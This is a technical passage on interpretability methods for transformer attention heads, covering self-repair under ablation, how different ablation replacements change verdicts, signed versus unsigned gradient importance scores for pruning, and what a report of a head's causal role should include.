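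$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\,\text{logit}-\Delta\,\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit. Resample ablation with unrelated text reduces this direct effect to about zero, a change of −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and the measured drop is two-fifths of the head's direct contribution. With a self-repair of 0.5, the logit would not change and the head would look irrelevant. With 0.7, the logit would rise by 0.2 and the head would look interfering, although its own output favours the right answer in all three cases.

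Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several families of models, using up to a million tokens of ordinary training text. For many heads in the later layers, the rest of the model partly repaired the effect of the ablation. The amount of repair varied widely from token to token. On some tokens it was larger than the head's direct effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. For some heads with a sizeable direct effect, they found no clear relation between that effect and the loss from ablation.

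Part of the repair involves no other head. Before computing the logits, a transformer applies LayerNorm or a similar step, which divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length. A useful head's output often points in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream. The new divisor $S'$ is then smaller than $S$, and everything that remains counts for more:

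$$\Delta\,\text{logit}=\Bigl(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Bigr)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\,\text{direct effect}$$

If the right token's logit is 15.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, losing a direct effect of 0.5 changes the logit by 0.31 − 0.51 = −0.20. A 2% change in scale would therefore account for all the repair in the example.

Rushing and Nanda say that LayerNorm explains perhaps 30% of self-repair, but they measured this figure as a share of the head's direct effect, not of the repair. The two shares can differ a lot. In the example, 30% of the direct effect is 0.15, which is half of the repair. Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise estimate.

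Another part comes from later neurons that normally cancel some of what the head writes. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. A few neurons can account for much of it. For one head in Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron of the 11,008 in the last layer offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons involved vary with the prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

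Backup heads, which can do a missing head's job, are the best-known form of self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found that the backups for the name movers in GPT-2 small also copy names in ordinary text, even when no head has been ablated. On the indirect-object task, the backups started copying names when given the input that the name movers normally read. One possible explanation for this self-repair is that the name movers leave a signal that the name has been copied. Removing them would remove that signal, so a later head that can copy names would do so. This is speculative, and Rushing and Nanda mention evidence against a general rule of this kind, including that induction heads don't seem to be repaired.

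Fitting all the gates together can reveal this kind of redundancy, but seeds may then disagree about which head is needed.

### Repair or standing opposition?

In the anti-erasure example, the neuron was already opposing the head's effect before the ablation, and it stopped once the head's output was gone. In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues argued that self-repair in general works this way. An ordinary ablation can't test this idea because it compares only two states, with the head and without it. A backup that switches on when a signal fails could produce the same two measurements as a neuron that always opposes the signal in proportion to its strength.

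Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal gradually. They took pairs of prompts that differ only in the fact that decides the answer, such as a true statement and a false version of it. If a component has activation $a$ on the current prompt and $a'$ on its partner, setting it to a value $v$ amounts to a dose of

$$d(v)=\frac{a+a'-2v}{a'-a}$$

The dose is +1 for the normal signal ($v=a$), 0 at the midpoint and −1 for the opposite answer's signal ($v=a'$). At each dose, they measured how much a later component contributed to the right answer. A component that switches on should stay flat and then rise at some point as the signal weakens. One with a standing connection should follow a straight line:

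$$E(d)=\text{own}+\gamma\,d$$

The slope $\gamma$ is the change in the component's contribution per unit of dose. If $\gamma$ is negative, the component contributes more as the signal weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight.

In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, one or two neurons carried more than half of the answer to true-or-false questions. Of 81 later components, mostly neurons, 68 had contributions whose slope against dose was reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to the contributions at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted those at +½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

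They also tested attention heads, using the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. They varied the signal from two of the three name movers and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven responded linearly, all with negative slopes. The copy-suppressing head, 10.7, had the steepest slope, at −0.886, and the next steepest was −0.127, for a backup head. Reducing the name movers' signal from +1 to 0 therefore raises head 10.7's contribution by 0.886 logits and that of the other six heads by 0.36 in total. The effects may overlap, but most of the apparent repair seems to occur because head 10.7 suppresses names less when the name movers' signal is weaker.

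The argument is weaker for the backup heads. A backup that gradually takes over as the name movers weaken would also have a negative slope, so "standing opposition" and "compensation" may describe the same behaviour. The lines are still evidence against a sudden switch in the backups' behaviour.

They don't establish that the relation is exactly linear either. The held-out doses lie between the fitted ones, where any smooth curve would do fairly well, and in the four larger models a quadratic curve predicted them better than the line did. Ahmad and colleagues also accept that their results don't rule out a component that is normally inactive and becomes active only under ablation. Gong and colleagues proved that single-head tests cannot detect this kind of perfectly dormant backup.

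LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate suggests. The difference may come from the interventions, because swapping one normal value for another is less likely to reduce the norm of the residual stream than replacing a head's output with something unrelated or with zeros.

### How the replacement changes the verdict

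The dose formula also shows why zero, mean and resample ablation can disagree. If a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of (3 + 1 − 0)/(1 − 3) = −2, twice the signal for "false". On the false statement, the dose is +2, twice the normal signal, which is also for "false". Zeroing the neuron therefore pushes the model towards "false" on both prompts instead of removing the neuron's information.

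Mean ablation with a reference average of 2 gives a dose of 0 for this pair, as intended. For a pair with activations of 2.6 and 2.4, the same replacement gives a dose of −5, because the dose is divided by the small difference between the two activations. Ahmad and colleagues also found this problem in GPT-2 small. Mean ablation of two name movers gave a median dose close to 0, but for one of them 40% of the prompt pairs fell outside the range from −1 to +1, compared with 8% for the other. Resample ablation within a balanced task is about equally likely to give a dose of roughly +1, which changes nothing, or −1, which reverses the signal. Some of what looks like erratic self-repair may therefore be variation in the dose.

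Zero ablation also disturbs LayerNorm more than the other methods. In Pythia-160M, a head in the last layer has no attention or feed-forward part after it, so only the final normalisation can compensate for its removal. Rushing and Nanda tested one such head on the tokens where its direct effects were largest. Resample ablation reduced the norm of the residual stream on 91% of these tokens, mean ablation on 99% and zero ablation on 100%. Zeroing another head in that layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been adding to it. In those cases, the head would be labelled interfering because of a change in scale.

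Gates have the same weakness, since a closed gate is a zero ablation. In a typical removal fit for syntax, about three-quarters of the gates are closed at once, which may take the residual stream far from its normal length. The open gates were fitted under those conditions, so their labels may not carry over when a mean replaces each missing output.

Mean ablation has a drawback of its own when there is no natural reference set. *Thinking Sparks!* describes a trial on competition mathematics in a distilled reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. Mean ablation of five "reasoning heads", which had appeared with the extra training, lowered the score from about 60 to about 50. Mean ablation of five heads from the original model's circuit did the same. The researchers blamed the reference average, because mathematics prompts differ so much in length, content and stage of reasoning, and they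 switched to zero ablation for their main experiments:

| Heads set to zero | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA (science) | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| reasoning heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| original model's heads | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| heads for trivia questions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Zeroing separates the groups, but that alone is no reason to trust it more than mean ablation. The two groups may be equally important for AMC, the competition used in the trial, in which case the mean-ablation result is correct. The last row looks like a breakdown of the whole model, because GPQA is a multiple-choice test and a model that could still name an option at random would get some questions right. In the 7-billion-parameter version, zeroing the trivia heads raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0 to 50.0. The researchers treat a large drop only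 as evidence that the model needs those heads when they are removed completely.

The choice of method doesn't always matter this much. Zero and mean ablation gave similar results for the maths heads that Bair and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B.

Li and colleagues score every set of heads in two ways so that they don't rely on one replacement. They zero the heads' outputs at the last position and measure how much of the shift in preference disappears. They also replace the outputs with averages from prompts with the opposite count and measure how closely this reproduces the shift. Zeroing might have a large effect because it disrupts the model generally, but general disruption is a harder explanation to defend when a replacement moves the answer by the right amount in the right direction. Conversely, a replacement can change the answer even when other heads would have preserved the shift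 after zeroing.

The two scores can favour different heads, so the choice of score can determine which set looks better. With all the Cs placed before the Bs, the twelve heads chosen using both scores removed 65.5% of the shift and reproduced 75.9% of it. Twelve heads chosen by a simpler method removed more (70.4%) but reproduced less (64.8%).

These prompts have no right answer, so the heads behind the shift cannot help or hurt performance on them. Li and colleagues therefore chose eight heads using yes-or-no versions of the symbol prompts and zeroed them in a task where the model judges which of two claims more reports support. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 when they zeroed random sets of eight heads from the same layers. As a group, the eight heads are facilitating for that task.

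### Holding the later heads still

Researchers can also prevent self-repair while measuring a head's importance. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) wanted to make a 1.7-billion-parameter model run more efficiently on long texts by replacing most of its heads with a simpler kind of attention. To decide which heads to keep, they replaced each head's output with its output on a matched prompt that had a different answer, while holding the outputs of all later attention heads at their normal values. They point out that later heads could otherwise compensate and hide the tested head's importance.

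Freezing the later heads also hides any head that works through them. Tan and colleagues find these hidden heads in a second step, where they pass on only the altered signal that an earlier head sends to the important heads already found. They repeat this step until they find no new contributors, which took about two rounds for retrieving information from long texts.

The freezing they describe applies only to attention heads, so feed-forward neurons and LayerNorm could still compensate for some of the ablation's effect. Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing LayerNorm as well, or at least avoiding zero ablation.

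In normal use, later heads respond to changes in earlier ones, so measuring a head's effect with the other heads frozen does not show how the model would actually behave. Freezing suits Tan and colleagues' purpose because they replace most heads at once, and a backup may well be among them. Someone who wants to delete only one head needs the total effect, which in the worked example is a fall of 0.2 rather than 0.5.

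## What an importance score leaves out

Many studies describe a head's contribution with one number. In the best-known example, Michel et al. (2019) tested how many heads a model could lose. They zeroed each of the 96 encoder heads in an English-to-French translation model in turn and measured BLEU, which was 36.05 for the intact model. Only eight removals changed the score significantly at the 0.01 level. Four lowered it, and the other four raised it by 0.15 to 0.24 points. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 96 tests, so most of the eight are probably real.

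To prune many heads at once, Michel and colleagues switched to a cheaper score:

$$I_h=\mathbb E_x\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal L(x)}{\partial G_h}\right|$$

Here $\mathcal L(x)$ is the loss on example $x$, and the derivative is how fast the loss changes as the head's gate $G_h$ moves slightly from 1. One forward and one backward pass over the data give the score for every head. But the score can't distinguish heads like the four that helped from those like the four that did harm.

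### How the sign disappears

Suppose one head has a gradient of −0.4 on every input and another has +0.4. The first head is helping, because turning it up would lower the loss, and the second is doing harm, because turning it up would raise the loss. Both have an importance score of 0.4 because the score ignores the gradient's sign.

Michel and colleagues took the absolute value to keep large positive and negative gradients on different examples from canceling, which they found crucial. The table also includes a head that is harmful on half the inputs and helpful on the rest.

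| Head | Gradient on half the inputs | Gradient on the other half | Signed mean | Absolute mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always helps | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Always harms | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| Mixed | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The absolute mean gives the first three heads the same score, and the signed mean gives the last two the same score. Together the two means separate all four heads, and both come from the same per-example gradients. For the absolute mean, the code has to take the absolute value for each example before summing over a batch, because otherwise positive and negative values can cancel.

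The missing sign also changes what "important" means. In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) studied OPT-66B, a language model with 64 layers of 72 heads. They scored the 64 feed-forward blocks by removing them one at a time, but considered this infeasible for 4,608 heads and used the gradient score instead. They call a component unimportant if removing it leaves performance unchanged or improves it. This definition fits the signed scores for feed-forward blocks, but the gradient score is unsigned, so a strongly harmful head counts as important and is among the last to be pruned.

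Researchers still use unsigned scores. *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (2026) applies the gradient score to models for tabular data. Tan and colleagues mark a head as critical if patching it changes their measure by at least 0.01 in either direction, so a head can count as critical because it does harm.

### What a sign can mean

Other researchers keep the sign, but it doesn't always indicate help or harm. In *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination*, Lu, Chu and colleagues (2025) compute the gradient for one next token in models that reason about images. They interpret a negative gradient as support for the right token and a positive one as potential harm, then rank heads by the gradient's absolute value. As they describe this analysis, the gates act after the output projection has mixed the heads, so a sign may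 not reflect the effect of the head it is assigned to. This doesn't affect their main method, which rescales heads before the projection.

Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) scored the heads of a classifier that detects prompt injection, text written to hijack a language model. A positive score means a head pushes the classifier towards the verdict "injection", and a negative score means it pushes towards "benign". A push towards "injection" helps on an attack but hurts on an innocent prompt, so the sign shows a head's causal role only when the correct answer is also known. When they removed the six heads that scored highest on correctly detected attacks, the classifier caught 257 fewer attacks and correctly passed 50 more innocent prompts, out of 30,000 prompts. As a group, these heads facilitated the classification of attacks and slightly interfered with that of innocent prompts.

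Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) give the sign a third meaning in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*. They study questions about a fact hidden in a long text, where the answer doesn't simply repeat the words of the relevant passage. They score each head by how much it adds to the right answer's logit from that passage, minus how much it adds from an equal length of other text. A negative score means the head's contribution comes mainly from elsewhere in the text. Disabling the most negative heads affected performance about as much as disabling random heads, so these heads were not interfering.

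### Small changes, full removal and stale scores

Even a correctly signed gradient describes only a slight change to the gate, whereas removal takes the gate all the way to 0. Suppose performance depends on one head's gate as

$$P(G)=3G-2G^2$$

With the gate fully open, performance is 1 and its slope is −1, so turning the head down a little helps. Extrapolating from that slope predicts that removing the head would raise performance by 1. But performance peaks when the gate is three-quarters open ($G=0.75$) and falls to 0 when it is shut, so removal actually lowers performance by 1. The head is therefore facilitating by the definition used here.

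Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse this kind of error for attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation. If $\delta$ is the change in the activation, $g$ the gradient of performance and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives, which describes curvature, then

$$\text{actual effect}=g\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta+\text{remainder}$$

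For the gate above, $\delta$ is −1, the first term is +1, the second is −2 and the remainder is 0, which gives the correct effect of −1. Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second term by the size of the first to get a reliability score. If the score is near 1, the estimate could have the wrong size or even the wrong sign, and for this gate it is 2. Calculating the second term takes about three times as long as a single backward pass.

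Most of the error in gradient estimates reportedly comes from how the rest of the network responds, so examining the component alone won't reveal it. *AtP* (2024) gives the example of attention weights that are already close to 0 or 1. A small change to a query barely moves these weights, so the gradient is near zero, but replacing the query completely can redirect the attention. For connections between components, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports an $R^2$ of only 0.27 between gradient estimates and actual patching, with the estimates about twice as large as the real effects.

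Scores also go out of date during pruning, because removing one head changes the importance of others. In the smooth version of the four-head model, performance changes linearly with each gate, so gradients exactly match the effects of removing single heads. C has a score of 3, and A, B and E have scores of 0. Removing the three lowest-scoring heads at once removes both A and B, and performance falls from 9 to −1. If the scores are recomputed after each removal, removing A raises B's score to 10, so B stays. Removing E then lowers C's score to 1, so C is removed next. Performance ends at 10, the best possible, whichever of the tied heads is removed first.

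*Greedy-Gnorm* (Guo and Sheridan, 2026) recomputes its scores in this way after every removal. With about 20% of its heads left, the paper's BERT model, a transformer used for text classification, was still 90.1% accurate, compared with 96.8% intact. The paper compares its method with random removal and with attention entropy, a measure of how widely a head spreads its attention. These comparisons don't isolate the benefit of recomputing, because the methods also use different scores.

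### Seven measures compared

The table compares the main measures for a model with $N$ heads. An evaluation is one test of the model on the whole dataset.

| Measure | Signed? | Background | Cost | Roles it can separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient score | no | intact model | one forward and one backward pass | irrelevant from the other two, if the gradient is reliable |
| Single removal | yes | intact model | $N+1$ evaluations | all three, though substitutes look irrelevant |
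| Shapley value | yes | average over many sets of heads | $2^N$ evaluations, or thousands with sampling | all three, on average |
| Lasso coefficient | yes | random sets with a few per cent of heads off | hundreds of evaluations | large helpful and harmful effects from the rest |
| Single sparse mask | no | one reduced model | one fit | heads kept from heads dropped |
| Activation patching | yes | other heads as they are on one of two matched prompts | one run per head and prompt pair | all three, but only for information that differs between the prompts |
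| Paired gates | yes, from two values | reduced models found by the fits | three fits per seed | all three, in those reduced models |

*See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) uses Lasso on 1,152 heads with 200 random removals, and uses the coefficients only to rank heads. This is sensible because most pairs of heads are never removed together in so few runs.

Head C in the four-head model shows how much the choice of measure matters:

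| Measure | Result for C | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient score | 3 | important |
| Single removal | −3 | facilitating |
| Shapley value | +1 (positive means helpful) | facilitating |
| Average effect with 5% of heads off | −2.8 | facilitating |
| Average effect with 90% of heads off | +0.6 | interfering |
| Best sparse mask | off | removable |
| Paired gates, λ = 0.05 | shut in both fits | interfering |
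| Paired gates, λ = 0.1 | follows the pressure | irrelevant |

With enough runs, a Lasso regression would estimate the average effects, except that its penalty would shrink them. The gate results again assume that each fit finds its best setting. Activation patching is missing because the rules don't specify what C outputs on a different prompt.

These results are all correct, because C helps when E is on and does slight harm when E is off. A single score can't express both facts, and a reader who sees only the label "important" or "removable" won't learn either of them.

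### Equal scores, different computations

Heads with the same score can do different jobs. In the ABA and ABB tasks that Nam and colleagues used, abstraction, induction and retrieval heads carry out different steps, but a high facilitation score gives all three kinds the same label.

Attention patterns don't supply what an importance score leaves out, because where a head attends doesn't determine what it writes. Gema and colleagues illustrate this with two heads that attend to "Eiffel Tower" when the right answer is "Yuki". One puts 30% of its attention there but adds almost nothing to the answer's logit, while the other puts 8% there and adds 1.3.

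A head can also change what it responds to while its measured importance stays small. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models three numbered facts about which points in a diagram are connected, then asked about fact 1. Adding a fixed vector to the models' early activations made Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B answer as if the prompt had asked about fact 2. This worked on all 512 prompts where the two questions had opposite answers.

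During this switch, the share of the response that depended on fact 2 rose by 79 and 97 percentage points in two later heads in Gemma. Yet restoring either head's original output reversed only 1.1% or 1.6% of the change in the answer. A score based on single heads would make both look almost irrelevant, although their responses had shifted from one fact to the other.

Mohapatra and Bassett also compared importance for the answer with influence on later components. In all four models, the pattern of influence changed more between tasks than the pattern of importance did. But the comparison included a later point in the residual stream, which accounted for at least 97.8% of the squared size of the importance pattern. For the heads alone, influence changed more than importance in two models and less in the other two. The switch from fact 1 to fact 2 is therefore better evidence that importance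 misses something about heads.

Knowing a head's causal role isn't enough to know what it computes, either. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) reports that removing 130 "repetition heads" lowered accuracy on an abstract pattern task by 5.5 percentage points, so as a group they were facilitating. After the removal, a classifier could still identify the pattern from later heads' outputs with 100% accuracy, so those outputs still contained information about the pattern. The model may have used that information less well, or the repetition heads may have contributed something else. The drop in accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

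### When a score is enough

Someone who only wants a smaller model may not need to know this. Michel and colleagues used the gradient score to prune 20% of the heads in their translation model and 40% in BERT without a noticeable loss in performance. The score worked better than ranking heads by the effect of removing each one. One possible reason is that taking the absolute value makes pruning less likely for heads that help on some inputs and harm on others, whose average removal effect may be close to zero.

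Bansal and colleagues removed about 70% of the heads in OPT-66B with little change in average accuracy over 14 tasks. Researchers can test a pruned model like this directly, and an error in ranking the heads would show up as lower performance, so knowing why a head was dispensable would add little.

A score that takes little compute to calculate is also useful for choosing which heads to test properly. Zhang and Wang recommend scoring all components with gradients, flagging the unreliable estimates and correcting only those. The heads that Gema and colleagues ranked highest matter as a group. Disabling the top 50 in Qwen3-8B reduced its score for matching the right answer from 0.401 to 0. But only two of the top ten were also in the top ten by activation patching, and Gema and colleagues warn against assuming that each head on their list matters individually.

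Pruning with an unsigned score tends to keep strongly interfering heads, even though removing them might improve the model. A score that is good enough for pruning is also poor evidence for a claim about mechanism. Nguyen and colleagues found heads whose removal improves arithmetic, but they point out that this doesn't reveal what the heads compute.

### What to report

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* chooses the five heads in GPT-2 small whose removal does the most damage on 100 copying prompts, then measures their effects on 100 new ones. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 for randomly chosen heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. The second comparison matters because four of the five heads are in the first two layers,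 where removing any head might do unusual damage.

The same heads did not clearly affect copying more than arithmetic. The p-value for the difference was 0.078 in the first run and 0.274 in a larger one, although the heads chosen in DistilGPT2, a smaller model, did pass this test. Accuracy could not have shown whether the heads affected copying more, because GPT-2 small got every arithmetic question wrong even when intact, so its arithmetic score could not fall.

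A report of a head's role should therefore state:

- the model, the task data, the performance measure and the intact model's score
- what replaced the head's output, and whether this happened before the output projection
- which other heads were on and, for fitted gates, the value of λ, the number of seeds and how often the head received its label
- the signed effect, its uncertainty, the margin for irrelevance and how much the effect varied between inputs
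- whether the prompts used to choose the head were separate from those used to measure its effect
- how random heads and other heads from the same layers performed in the same test
- any evidence about what the head computes, kept separate from its causal role

A short version for the five heads in GPT-2 small might read: "With all other heads on, zeroing one of these heads before the output projection lowers the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 on average (95% interval 0.35 to 0.47) on 100 new copying prompts. The average drop is 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for other heads from the same layers. We don't know what the heads compute or whether the effect is specific to copying."
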